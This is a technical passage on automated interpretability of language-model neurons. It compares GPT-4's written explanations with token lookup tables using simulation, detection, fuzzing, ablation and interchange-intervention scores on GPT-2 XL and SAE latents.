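OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, with explanations that scored at least 0.8. It described most of these neurons as not very interesting and said that the vast majority of its explanations score poorly. Lee and colleagues measured an average score of 0.121 for the original prompt with GPT-4 as explainer, using ten random neurons from each of the 48 layers. Scores are lower in later layers, and the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores are mostly in early layers. Scores were also lower for larger subject models, and OpenAI suggested this might be because later layers are harder to explain.

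These scores depend on the whole procedure, including the simulator. Lee and colleagues selected neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data, wrote new explanations for them with GPT-4 and the original prompt, and scored those with their own simulator. The new explanations averaged 0.228. Their simulator was weaker than OpenAI's, and OpenAI's published explanations had been further refined. Some decline was also likely because choosing neurons for their high scores favours those whose first scores were high partly by chance.

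Explanations may do much better with human raters than with the simulator. Five members of Lee and colleagues' team rated explanations from 1 to 5 while looking at the neurons' activations in OpenAI's online viewer, without knowing which prompt had produced each explanation. For neurons chosen by the same 0.35 threshold, GPT-4's explanations from the original prompt averaged 4.37. Evidently, an explanation can look right to an expert even when it predicts the activations poorly.

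Better explainers help to some extent. The average score rises with the capability of the explainer model, but OpenAI found that GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than humans did. Atkinson and Feucht describe the improvement from larger explainers as slow. Low scores may also come from the neurons themselves. To test this, Bills and colleagues looked for better units, by searching for directions in the activations of a layer. A direction is a weighted combination of the layer's numbers, so it has a value at each token, just as a neuron does. The search starts from a random direction and repeats two steps:

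1. GPT-4 explains the direction, and the simulator predicts its values from the explanation.
2. The researchers hold these predictions fixed and adjust the weights to increase the correlation between the direction's values and the predictions.

In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Some directions in that layer can therefore be described in a sentence, even though few of its neurons can. But the search is designed to produce high scores by changing each direction to fit its explanation, so these scores do not show that the model uses the directions.

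### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation requires a prediction for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced scores that take less compute, designed for explaining very large numbers of SAE latents. Two of them, detection and fuzzing, replace the predicted activations with yes-or-no questions.

In detection, a researcher gives a language model the explanation and a mix of passages that do and don't activate the unit, and asks which ones do. The score is based on the share of correct answers. For example, a test for the real "on Wednesday" neuron might include seven passages with "on" and a day name, three with "on Facebook", which also activates it, and ten random passages with neither. A model that applies the explanation "days of the week" correctly would miss only the three "on Facebook" passages, for a score of 17 out of 20,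 or 85%. The explanation "any text at all" would score 50%.

Fuzzing tests whether an explanation identifies the right tokens within a passage, which detection does not. The researcher marks certain tokens in each passage and asks a language model whether, given the explanation, those tokens should activate the unit. In passages that activate the unit, the marked tokens are the ones where it fires. In the other passages, Neuronpedia's implementation, *eleuther_fuzz*, marks random tokens in the same proportion. An explanation that only names the topic of a passage may do well in detection and worse in fuzzing, because it doesn't say which words matter.

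Unlike top-and-random scoring, Neuronpedia's version also samples activating passages from different parts of the unit's range, including weak activations. If "on Facebook" produces only moderate activations, it may be missing from a sample of the strongest excerpts but will probably appear in a sample from the whole range. However, yes-or-no scores don't measure how strongly the unit fires, so a judge gets the same credit for recognising a passage with an activation of 1 as for one with an activation of 6.

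A third way to score an explanation is to have a language model write new text that fits it, then measure how active the unit is on that text. Atkinson and Feucht describe a method called Summarize and Score (SASC) that does this. The score is the unit's average value on the new text minus its average on unrelated text, measured in standard deviations. To produce the explanation, SASC first finds the short word sequences with the highest activations in a body of text, which gives something close to a token table, and a language model summarises the list. In a test on artificial units with known descriptions, SASC recovered 88% of the descriptions. When the researchers restricted the text or added a lot of noise, it recovered about 67%.

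### Later ways to write explanations

Bills and colleagues prompted GPT-4 without fine-tuning it. In 2024, other researchers fine-tuned one model to explain neurons and another to simulate them. The explainer writes several descriptions of each neuron, the simulator scores them, and the researchers keep the highest-scoring one. Fine-tuning and selection together improved the descriptions while keeping the cost low. The chosen description needs a test on other text, since the highest of several scores tends to be too high.

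Other methods don't limit an explanation to a single sentence. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a method that writes several descriptions for each unit, then measures how much they differ and how well each matches the unit's activations. An earlier label for one unit in layer 47 presented it as responding to one concept, but PRISM found several distinct ones.

*NeuronScope* (2026) divides the problem among several language-model agents. One of them writes a comprehensive first explanation from the text that most activates the neuron. The system breaks this down into simple conditions, groups the conditions, and writes and refines an explanation for each group. If *D*ₖ is the part of the neuron's behaviour in group *k*, the aim is to find the sentence

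*E*ₖ\* = the *E* with the highest Score(*E*, *D*ₖ),

where the score measures how well the sentence predicts activations on text that the explainer has not seen. For the "on Wednesday" neuron, one sentence could cover days of the week after "on" and another could cover "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". In terms of denotations, the full explanation then picks out every string that belongs to ⟦*E*₁⟧ or ⟦*E*₂⟧.

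Using more sentences makes a polysemantic neuron easier to describe, but it also makes the explanation more like a lookup table, which it would become with a separate sentence for each token. A fair comparison of two methods should therefore account for how many sentences each one uses. It should also test the combined explanation on the neuron's full behaviour, because an explanation can fit its own group well even if the groups leave out much of what the neuron does.

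*Self-explaining SAE features* explains latents without using text excerpts. Each SAE latent has a vector that it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The researcher writes a prompt that asks the subject model about a placeholder word, "X", and replaces the residual stream at that position with the latent's vector. The model then continues the text as if "X" meant whatever the vector represents. This requires no second model and no search for strong activations, but the answer depends heavily on how much the researcher scales the vector. If the scale is too small, the model often gives a wide range of contradictory explanations, and a scale that is too small or too large can lead to false or very vague ones. The researcher still needs a simulation or detection test to find out whether the answer predicts when the latent fires.

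### What a sentence keeps and what it loses

A row of the lookup table for GPT-2 XL contains 50,257 numbers, while a written explanation has at most about 60 tokens. The sample excerpts in Bills and colleagues' prompt show what this compression does. Two excerpts, with 56 tokens in all, accompany "present tense verbs ending in 'ing'". Six of the tokens have positive activations:

| Token | Where it occurs | Activation | Fits the explanation? |
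|---|---|---|---|
| "earing" | "reappearing" | 4.24 | Yes |
| "aping" | "escaping" | 4.12 | Yes |
| "disappearing" | "disappearing" | 2.83 | Yes |
| "the" | "escaping the studio" | 1.83 | No |
| "affecting" | "warmly affecting" | 1.60 | Yes |
| Quotation mark | after "very sneaky" | 0.44 | No |

The sentence describes the grammar that connects four of these tokens, whereas a table shows "earing" and "aping" only as word fragments with high averages. But the sentence omits that "earing" has more than twice the activation of "affecting", and it leaves out "the", which also has a higher activation than "affecting". If a simulator predicted 1 for the four verbs and 0 for everything else, its correlation with the activations would be 0.91, with negative activations counted as 0. The missing details lower the score only slightly here because the excerpts are short and the four verbs account for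 most of the activity.

A sentence has the clearest advantage over a table of tokens when a neuron's activation depends on context. In the example for "words related to physical medical conditions", the activation is 4.46 on "arrest" in "cardiac arrest", and slightly negative on "cardiac". Unlike a table, the sentence lets a simulator predict activity on "arrest" in a medical report and none in a police report, provided that the simulator can distinguish the two uses. In the community example, the strongest activation is on "this" in "we're all in this together". The sentence conveys the link to community, which a table of single tokens couldn't, but it doesn't indicate that the activation peaks on "this" rather than on "together".

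## Which predicts a neuron's firing better

OpenAI's researchers compared written explanations with token lookup tables on GPT-2 XL, layer by layer. As Atkinson and Feucht describe, the researchers predicted a neuron's activations in three ways: from GPT-4's explanation of the excerpts that activated the neuron most strongly, from the table, and from an explanation GPT-4 wrote after seeing only the table's top entries.

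### Sentence and table in GPT-2 XL

The explanation written from the table helps show why a sentence predicts firing better or worse than a table. It contains no information that the table lacks, so if it scores lower than the table, the loss comes from compressing the table into a sentence and having the simulator turn the sentence back into numbers. The explanation written from excerpts goes through the same simulator, but GPT-4 had also seen the words around each token. If it scores higher than the explanation written from the table, those surrounding words probably helped.

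Suppose, with made-up scores, that the table reaches 0.40, the explanation of the table 0.25 and the explanation of the excerpts 0.30. Putting the table into words would then lower the score by 0.15, and adding context would raise it by only 0.05, so the table would still predict better. The explanation of the excerpts predicts better than the table only if context raises the score by more than the wording lowers it.

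Atkinson and Feucht report that the scores were generally low and fell with the neuron's depth in the model. Tables also get worse with depth, so low scores in late layers don't mean that a table would do better there. The method of Foote and colleagues, which adds context where needed, also did worse in later layers. They attribute the decline to more complex behaviour in those layers, which a limited set of example texts captures less completely. Explanations written from a few excerpts have the same problem.

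The comparison can also show that a single neuron depends on context. If a written explanation predicts the neuron's firing better than the token table does, even on the text used to build the table, the neuron must depend on context, because no rule based only on the current token can predict better than the table on that text. OpenAI's team found the simile neurons this way. A table has the same entry for "like" in "she ran like a deer" and in "I like tea". The team also found a neuron that responds to a break in a pattern, which no property of a single token can reveal.

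Leo Gao, a member of the team, was the first to notice that GPT-4's explanations were generally too broad. Simulation scores can miss this because they use only a few texts per neuron.

### Testing explanations on chosen sentences

Huang and colleagues looked for such errors directly. They randomly chose 300 of the about 1,700 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of the model's neurons. This choice favoured GPT-4, since most other neurons' explanations had scored far lower. They then built two sets of test sentences for each chosen neuron.

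One set tested whether the neuron fires wherever the explanation implies it should. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence around each. For "words expressing appreciation, importance, or overlooking", the list began with "grateful" and ended with "forgive".

The other set tested whether the neuron fires elsewhere. The researchers searched a large body of text for token sequences that activate the neuron, and recorded the sentences containing them. GPT-3.5 then judged which sequences fit the explanation. For the explanation "color-related words", for example, GPT-3.5 picked "green", "brown", "silver", "white" and "blue" from a list of 20 words that also contained "phoenix" and "grandchildren".

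The researchers checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and removed those that were wrong or ambiguous. Most of the mistakes involved explanations about spelling, because GPT-3.5 receives tokens, not letters. A simple program decided which strings fit these explanations.

On average, neurons fired on 64% of the strings that fit GPT-4's explanations of them (precision), and 50% of the strings that activated a neuron fit its explanation (recall). The average F1 was 0.56, compared with 0 when the researchers paired the explanations with randomly chosen neurons. The explanations therefore contain real information about their neurons, but Huang and colleagues concluded that it would be risky to depend on them in practical work.

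Across the 300 neurons, the correlation between F1 and the simulation score was −0.1, so a higher simulation score did not indicate a more accurate explanation among these neurons. But all of them had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is usually weaker when one quantity varies so little. A sample that included neurons with scores of 0.1 or 0.4 might have given a positive correlation.

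Part of the error may also come from the test. The zero threshold counts even the faintest activation as firing, so some of the missed firings may have been too weak to matter. GPT-3.5's sentences may differ from the text in which the neuron usually fires, and OpenAI warned that even high-scoring explanations could do badly on unfamiliar text because they describe a correlation and not the mechanism behind it. But weak activations can't account for all of the errors, and an explanation that holds only for familiar text is still incomplete.

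### Errors that a table would avoid

One neuron had the explanation "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". To test it, Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed in a single adjective, such as "The pandemic had a negligible impact on the economy" and the same sentence with "drastic". The neuron's activations on words like "drastic", "major" and "enormous" were distributed similarly to its activations on words meaning small, so it seems to respond to words for size, whether large or small. In a manual check of 100 explanations that had missed some firings, at least six had missed the opposite of the concept they named. One mentioned the word "below" and related phrases, but its neuron also fired on "above".

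A lookup table would avoid this mistake, because its entry for "drastic" comes from the neuron's activations on "drastic", regardless of what the word has in common with "negligible". It would also avoid many of the false alarms. A neuron explained as responding to four-digit years fired on "1959" in one sentence but not on "2003" in another. Another, explained as responding to reflexive pronouns, fired on "themselves" but not on "herself". If these differences hold across contexts, a table will include them, whereas an explanation that names a category gives the same prediction for every member.

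In most cases, however, the missed firings had no clear relation to the explanation, although they often shared a coherent concept of their own. Polysemantic neurons would produce this pattern. A table can still predict when such a neuron fires, as long as each of the neuron's concepts corresponds to particular tokens.

Explanations based on the form of words, such as their spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. Form-based explanations are the most like a list of tokens, and a reader can apply them without judging how closely two ideas are related.

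Huang and colleagues compared the explanations only with random pairings in this test, not with a lookup table. A table would probably make the opposite kind of error. It should have high recall, because it should have a positive entry for nearly every token on which the neuron is known to fire, but it would also predict firings in contexts where the neuron does not fire. Foote and colleagues' single-token table erred in this direction, though on a different model and with a different firing threshold.

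Huang and colleagues also tested groups of neurons. For each explanation, they selected the neurons whose explanations were closest to it in meaning and trained a linear probe on their activations. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, plus a constant, and predicts that a string fits the explanation if the result is above zero. They also trained probes on randomly selected neurons. The table gives the F1 scores.

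| Neurons in the probe | Selected by explanation | Selected at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The explanation helps a great deal in choosing a single neuron, but when the probe uses 16 neurons, random selection does almost as well. Huang and colleagues suggest that a probe of that size already includes most of the relevant neurons. Another possible reason is that many neurons carry a little information about each concept, and training the probe is enough to combine it. In either case, if a researcher has a set of labelled sentences and can train a probe, the written explanations add little to how accurately a group of neurons identifies a concept.

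### How a half-wrong explanation can score perfectly

Huang and colleagues show how explanations can have simulation scores above 0.8 and still do poorly on chosen sentences. Each neuron's simulation score comes from ten texts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". The five strongest texts all contain "2000", and the explanation predicts those activations correctly. The error affects the score only if "2001" appears in one of the random texts.

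If a fraction *n* of all texts contains "2001", the probability that at least one of the five random texts does is

1 − (1 − *n*)⁵ ≈ 5*n*

For *n* = 0.1%, this is about 0.5%. The explanation would therefore get a perfect score 99.5% of the time if "2001" is also absent from the five strongest texts. You would need 693 random texts for an even chance of finding the error.

Finding a "2001" in the ten texts would not lower the score much. Suppose each text has 64 tokens, "2000" occurs five times and "2001" once, and the simulator predicts the same activation on all six tokens and zero elsewhere. If the neuron is equally active on each "2000" and inactive on every other token, the correlation is still 0.91, well above the 0.8 that OpenAI used to pick out its best explanations.

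The error on "2001" matters in ordinary use even though the word is rare, because "2000" is rare too. If the two years are equally common in ordinary text, half of the explanation's predicted firings will be wrong there, and its correlation with the activations over a very large sample will be about 0.71. The score on ten texts is higher because choosing the strongest texts adds many occurrences of "2000" but none of "2001". Huang and colleagues correct this imbalance by drawing test strings from everything the explanation covers. Half of the strings would contain "2001", so the precision would be 0.50.

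The example proves that an explanation can have a large error and still get a high simulation score, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The measured precision of 0.64 is better evidence of that, and it suggests that explanations with very high scores are commonly too broad, though usually by less than in the example.

### Scores that need no explanation

Mixing strong texts with random ones also affects the score in another way. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's release, which includes the test texts, the real activations and GPT-4's simulated activations. The simulated activations had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real ones. Chen then tried a rule that uses neither the explanation nor the words in the texts.

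For each neuron, OpenAI's files first list the five texts that activate it most strongly. A rule that predicts 1 on every token of those five texts and 0 on every token of the others had an average correlation of 0.227, and it did better than GPT-4's simulations on 287 of the 400 neurons. Predicting a text's true average activation for each of its tokens reached 0.288, the highest possible score for a prediction that stays the same throughout each text.

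Such a rule can score above zero even though it doesn't indicate which token activates the neuron. Suppose that, of two four-token texts, the first has the activations 0, 0, 8, 0 and the second has only zeros. A rule that predicts 1 for every token in the first text and 0 for every token in the second has a correlation of 0.38 with the activations, because it distinguishes the text that activates the neuron from the one that doesn't.

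Chen uses a standard formula to separate the two kinds of credit:

*r* = *r*w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + *r*b η η̂

Here *r*w is the correlation within texts, after subtracting each text's own average, and *r*b is the correlation between the texts' average real activations and their average predictions. η² is the share of the variation in the real activations that comes from differences between texts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. The predictions of the rule based on file order vary only between texts, so η̂ is 1, which makes the first term zero and leaves only the second.

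GPT-4 did not see the order of the files, so it could not have used this shortcut. The rule also can't predict activations on new text, which isn't sorted by how strongly it activates a neuron. Chen chose the rule after looking at the data, which tends to make a rule look better than it is. Even so, the result suggests that an explanation could score 0.160 by describing only the topic of the strongest texts, without identifying a single active token. As Chen points out, credit for the topic is legitimate, because the kind of text that activates a neuron is a fact about that neuron. But the overall score doesn't show how much of the credit is for the topic.

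To check whether the explanations matter, Chen scored them again with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among listed answers instead of writing text. With GPT-4's explanations, Jev's predictions had an average correlation of 0.197 with the real activations. When Chen shuffled the explanations among the neurons, the average fell to 0.017. A neuron's own explanation did better than the shuffled one for 334 of the 400 neurons, so GPT-4's explanations contain information specific to each neuron.

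Jev's average score was 0.037 higher than GPT-4's simulations, but 0.027 of this lead came from differences between texts. On a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the activations, Jev scored 0.074 and GPT-4 scored 0.083, a difference too small to show which is better. A higher simulation score can therefore reflect better predictions of which texts activate a neuron, with little improvement in predicting which tokens do.

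Chen proposes two conditions for treating a score as evidence about an explanation. The score must be higher than that of the best rule that ignores the explanation, and it must not be higher when the explanation is shuffled. On the GPT-2 XL neurons, Jev fails the first condition because its score of 0.197 is below the best rule's 0.227. It passes both on a set of texts that Chen built for 49 SAE latents in GPT-2 Small. Chen cut these texts into passages of 64 tokens so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere, and added some random passages. Jev's average correlation was 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and rules based on a token's position scored close to zero. Of the 0.331, 0.285 came from differences within texts. At least for these latents, a written explanation helps to predict which tokens are active.

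### Levels and rankings

Chen's results cast doubt on how high the scores are, but they don't show that researchers have ranked explanations wrongly. If a shortcut raises every score by a similar amount, the best explanation still comes first. Chen tested this by comparing the 49 latents' scores on the new passages with their scores on short snippets stored by Neuronpedia. In these snippets, the strongest activation is nearly always in the middle, so a rule that predicts activity only on the middle token reaches a correlation of about 0.72. Jev averaged 0.478 on the snippets and 0.331 on the new passages, but the two sets of scores put the latents in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.73.

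A further experiment showed that the snippets scored higher because they were short, not because their strongest activation was in the middle. With everything else equal, 17-token texts scored 0.084 higher than 64-token texts, while centring changed scores by only −0.006. The data did not meet the criterion Chen had set beforehand for a distorted ranking. However, the test was not very sensitive. When Chen added a cue for the middle token to half of the latents, the test did not detect it in any of 200 trials, so shortcuts may still have distorted some rankings.

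Fuzzing, which asks a language model whether the marked tokens in a passage fit an explanation, allows an even easier shortcut, which is to count the marks. Neuronpedia's software marks as many random tokens in each inactive passage as there are active tokens in the average activating passage. But in the activating passages, it marks only tokens with at least 30% of the passage's highest activation, so the inactive passages have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9. Given the number of marks in the inactive passages, a rule that only counts marks classifies 96.9% of the passages correctly when both kinds have equal weight. The language models that judged the same passages by the explanations classified 83.8% correctly.

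Those models do not seem to have relied on the number of marks. When Chen gave both kinds of passage the same pattern of marks, the counting rule's accuracy fell to chance, while that of one judge, Llama 3.1 70B, changed by only 0.1 percentage points. So a judge may not use a shortcut even when it would have raised its score. A published score of 84% still needs the counting rule's score beside it, because readers cannot tell from the 84% alone whether the judge used the explanation.

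Comparing model-written explanations with token tables raises a related problem, because both methods can get credit just for separating active texts from inactive ones. Reporting each method's within-text correlation on the same texts would show which is better at finding the active tokens.

### Explanations for untrained models

High scores can also come from units that are trivially easy to explain. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports a test with Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained SAEs on ordinary Pythia models and on versions with random weights. In some of the random versions, the vectors that represent tokens were also random, and in another they came from the trained model.

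Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 latents from each SAE and judged the explanations by fuzzing. The scores for trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped across the layers, but random versions of the smallest model scored lower than trained ones. Earlier researchers had also found that scores could distinguish trained single-layer models from random ones. The overlap therefore occurs in larger models but not in all models.

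A control version used the trained weights but replaced each token's vector with fresh random noise every time the token occurred, so "papers" had a different vector in each place. The explanations for its latents scored close to chance. In the random models, as in trained ones, each token had the same vector everywhere, even if that vector was random, and this consistency is enough for an SAE to find latents that respond to particular tokens.

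The researchers suggest how it might survive many layers of random weights. Suppose a vector *x* is a sum of a few components out of many, *x* = *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the components and *z* lists their amounts, most of which are zero. Multiplying by a weight matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. This changes the components but not the amounts in *z*, so an SAE can in principle still recover them. Random networks may also add structure of this kind. Small artificial examples gave some support to both ideas, but the researchers did not settle which matters more in transformers.

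To measure how widely a latent's activity is spread over different tokens, the researchers took the texts that most activate it and calculated the share *p*(*t*) of its total activation that falls on each token *t*. The token entropy is then

*H* = −Σ *p*(*t*) log *p*(*t*),

where the sum runs over all the tokens with some activation. If a latent responds only to "papers", one share is 1 and the entropy is 0. With logarithms to base 2, a latent that is equally active on seven day names has an entropy of 2.8, and one that is equally active on 16 unrelated tokens has an entropy of 4.

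| Version of the model | Token entropy | Fuzzing score in the largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Rises with depth | High |
| Random weights | Usually lower than in the other versions | Similar to trained |
| Trained weights, new random vector at each occurrence | High throughout | Close to chance |

In the random models, latents with higher entropy tended to have lower scores. The trend was weaker in the trained model, where some latents had both high entropy and high scores. For these latents, Llama had found something that many different tokens had in common and that a sentence could express compactly.

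A written explanation can obscure the simple pattern behind a latent that responds to a single token. One latent in an untrained model was active on "trainers" in its three strongest examples, which were about people at a tennis club, equipment for practising medical tasks, and running shoes. Llama's explanation began with "Nouns denoting people who train others" and then mentioned units of measurement and abbreviations. A latent in another random model was active on the fragment "lat", as in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the name "Dovlatov". Its explanation was "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts", with examples such as locations and people. In both cases, a table listing just the token would have been shorter and more accurate.

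Entropy ignores the surrounding words, so a latent that is active on "stop" only after "don't" has an entropy of 0, just like one that is active on every "stop". High entropy also does not prove that a latent represents an abstract idea, as the control version shows. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* therefore treats entropy as a rough indication of complexity. It argues that a high average score is not evidence that SAEs on trained models find anything of interest, but it does not claim that they find nothing.

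The experiment used SAE latents in the residual stream, so it doesn't show how ordinary MLP neurons in a random model would score. But the same doubt applies to any average over units. If many units respond to single tokens, written explanations can score well on average without predicting anything that a table doesn't. A better measure is the difference between the written explanation's score and the table's score for each unit.

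### Where a token table is enough

GPT-4's explanations predict activations better than chance, both on Huang and colleagues' sentences and in Chen's comparison with shuffled explanations. The claim that a written explanation predicts better than a table is well supported only for neurons that depend on context in a way a sentence can express. There is little reason to assume it holds for GPT-2 XL's neurons in general, because average scores are low and errors are frequent even among the best explanations.

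The correlation between a table's predictions and a neuron's activations on new text limits how much a written explanation could improve on the table. If the correlation is 0.95, even a perfect explanation could add only 0.05. Correlations this high are most likely in the earliest layers, where activations depend heavily on the current token, and for SAE latents that respond to one word. A table is also enough for a polysemantic neuron if each of its meanings corresponds to fixed tokens, even if the neuron is hard to describe in words.

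If the table's correlation is low, a sentence might do better. It should help if the neuron's strongest excerpts have something in common besides their tokens, as with similes, but it may not if the relevant context is hard to see in a few excerpts. Gibson's neuron for British and American English, for example, may depend on a spelling many words earlier.

A sentence could also be useful for rare words, since a table has no reliable entry for them. In Huang and colleagues' precision test, neurons fired on 64% of the words that fit their explanations, which gives a rough idea of how far to trust a sentence here. The test included words that GPT-4 had seen when writing the explanations, so the figure is probably lower for words it had not seen. In one failure, a neuron for "color-related words" did not fire on "magenta", although it did fire on other colours.

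Starting with the table is also cheaper. Explaining every neuron in GPT-2 XL once would take about 718 million prompt tokens at the average prompt length Lee and colleagues measured, not counting scoring. A researcher who only wants to predict when neurons fire can build the tables first, test them on new text, and request written explanations for the neurons the tables predict badly.

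## How causal tests of an explanation work

To test whether a neuron affects what the model writes next, a researcher has to change the neuron's activation and observe the output. Bills and colleagues replaced a neuron's activations with ones GPT-4 had simulated from an explanation of the neuron, while Huang and colleagues used activations from a different prompt. A neuron can score perfectly on one of these tests and fail the other.

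### Replacing a neuron with its simulation

Ablation means removing part of a network, or overwriting its activity, to see what depends on it. The ablation score compares three runs of the subject model on the same text *x*. A normal run gives *m*(*x*), the probabilities of every possible next token at each position. In another run, the researcher overwrites the neuron's activation at each token with the simulated value. In the last run, the researcher overwrites it with the neuron's average activation over all tokens. As Atkinson and Feucht set it out, the score is

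score = 1 − E[JSD(*m*(*x*, simulated), *m*(*x*))] / E[JSD(*m*(*x*, mean), *m*(*x*))]

where E is an average over texts and token positions. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For probabilities *P* and *Q* over tokens *t*, with *M* = (*P* + *Q*) / 2 as their midpoint, it is

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P*(*t*) log₂(*P*(*t*) / *M*(*t*)) + ½ Σ *Q*(*t*) log₂(*Q*(*t*) / *M*(*t*))

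The divergence is 0 if *P* and *Q* are identical and 1 if they have no possible token in common.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that after "The year after 2000 is" the model normally gives "2001" a probability of 0.8 and one other word the remaining 0.2. Setting a neuron to its average activation lowers the probability of "2001" to 0.5, for a divergence of 0.0731 from the normal prediction. Setting it to the simulated activation lowers the probability to 0.7, for a divergence of 0.0097. The ablation score is 1 − 0.0097 / 0.0731, or about 0.87.

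A score of 1 means that the model behaves the same with the simulated neuron as with the real one. A score of 0 means that the simulation preserves the output no better than the neuron's average activation does, and a negative score means it does worse. The average is a sensible baseline because predicting it requires no explanation. Setting the activation to zero would be less suitable because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, zero is an arbitrary value for a model and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. If a neuron's activation is usually around 3, setting it to zero disturbs the model so much that even a poor simulation looks good by comparison.

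The simulated activations also need the right scale. The simulator's predictions go up to 10, which would give a neuron that normally reaches 2 far too large an effect. The researcher therefore multiplies each prediction by a constant *c* and adds a constant *d*. Bills and colleagues calculated these constants from the correlation between predicted and real activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) instead searched for the values that give the highest ablation score on a separate set of inputs. This produced noticeably higher scores but took more computation.

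### Why the test was little used

The main obstacle to ablation scoring was the number of runs. A correlation score needs only the real activations from GPT-2 XL, and one run on a text gives these for all 307,200 neurons. An ablation score needs two more runs per text for each neuron, so covering the whole model on a single text takes 614,400 more runs.

Bills and colleagues also found the correlation to be a reasonable stand-in, and a short calculation shows why. If *r* is the correlation and the researcher has chosen *c* and *d* to fit the real activations as closely as possible, the average squared error of the simulated activations is (1 − *r*²) times the error from using the neuron's mean. A single neuron usually has a small effect, and for small changes the Jensen-Shannon divergence grows with the square of the change. If the neuron affects the output about equally strongly at every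 token, the divergences have the same ratio as the squared errors, so

ablation score ≈ 1 − (1 − *r*²) = *r*²

A correlation of 0.8 then corresponds to an ablation score of about 0.64, and the average correlation of 0.160 that Chen found for GPT-4's simulations corresponds to about 0.03. The two scores rank explanations in much the same order, but mediocre explanations have ablation scores well below their correlations.

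Oikarinen and Weng found such a quadratic relationship in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They used a variant of the score that measures changes in the network's prediction error. The three earlier explanation methods they tested averaged about 0.02 or less. Their own method, which describes a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts, averaged 0.07, with a correlation of 0.38. They also report that most explanations from Bills and colleagues scored very close to 0 when the test used only random text.

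Random inputs matter because a neuron's weaker activations also affect the network's output. When Oikarinen and Weng set neurons in the image network ResNet-50 to zero one at a time, the 0.2% of images that most activated a neuron accounted for 1.5% of its total effect on the network's predictions, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. A language model's neurons fire more rarely, so their effects may be more concentrated. But if the pattern is similar in language models, an explanation based on a few top excerpts leaves out most of what a neuron does.

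An ablation score also doesn't measure how much a neuron matters. It is a ratio, so a neuron that barely affects the output can score as highly as one that the model depends on. If a neuron has no effect, the score is 0 divided by 0. A high score also doesn't show what the neuron is for. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. In either case, the explanation "periods" would predict the activations perfectly and score 1.

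### Swapping values between two prompts

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares ablation to the study of brain lesions, in which researchers infer that a region was involved in a behaviour if damage to that region impairs the behaviour. Ablation therefore tests a simple hypothesis, which specifies only whether the targeted part is intact. "This neuron represents the year" is a more detailed hypothesis. If it is true, giving the neuron the value it takes for a different year should make the model answer as if it had read that year.

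Huang and colleagues tested this kind of hypothesis with interchange interventions. Their illustration uses the template "The year after *Y* is", which a model should complete with *Y* + 1. The researcher picks two versions of the prompt. The base is the prompt that the model will complete, here with 2023, and the source supplies the replacement values, here with 2000. The test then has three steps:

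1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the values of the chosen neurons at a chosen token.
2. Run the model on "The year after 2023 is", but give those neurons the recorded values at the corresponding token. The rest of the model works as usual, so later layers react to the change.
3. Check the most probable next token. If the neurons carry the year, it should be "2001".

In symbols, let *M*(*s*) be the full state of the model when it reads the source *s*, and let *z* be the value of neuron *a* in that state at token position *t*. Let *M*[*a* ← *z*](*b*) be the model's state when it reads the base *b* with the neuron held at *z* at that position. The function τ extracts the behaviour of interest from a state, such as the predicted year. The explanation passes as a causal claim if, for every base and source,

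τ(*M*[*a* ← *z*](*b*)) = τ(*M*(*s*))

An answer of "2024" would mean the swap had no effect on the prediction. An answer such as "the" or "1987" would mean the swap disturbed the computation without transferring the year. Both outcomes violate the equation and count equally as failures.

The model has to solve the task before the swap. If GPT-2 XL already answered "2010" to "The year after 2000 is", the experimenter could not tell whether a wrong answer after the swap meant that the neuron does not encode the year or that the model cannot add one to it.

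### From one swap to a score

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs for which the swap gives the expected output:

IIA = (pairs with the source's answer after the swap) / (all pairs)

The researcher can swap a single chosen neuron or thousands together. To compare ways of choosing neurons, Huang and colleagues defined IIA@*K*, the accuracy when the swap includes the top *K* percent of neurons in a ranking. They compared a ranking by GPT-4's explanations with the token-activation correlation baseline and with random choice, at *K* = 1, 6, 12, 25, 50, 75 and 100. In one layer of GPT-2 XL, these are 64, 384, 768, 1,600, 3,200, 4,800 and all 6,400 neurons. The three methods must give the same result at *K* = 100 because they all select every neuron.

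Even then, accuracy can still be below 100%, because swapping a whole MLP layer changes only what that layer adds to the residual stream. The token's own vector and the earlier layers' outputs still come from the base, so the later layers receive a mixture of 2023 and 2000.

### The twelve tasks

Huang and colleagues grouped explanations by concept, so that "numbers, particularly two-digit numbers" and "numerical values related to quantity" both count as numbers. Six concepts covered about 27% of the explanations for GPT-2 XL, or 80,000 neurons. They used two tasks for each concept, because neurons with the same vague explanation may have different functions. A neuron in an early layer might detect a number, and one in a later layer might compare two numbers.

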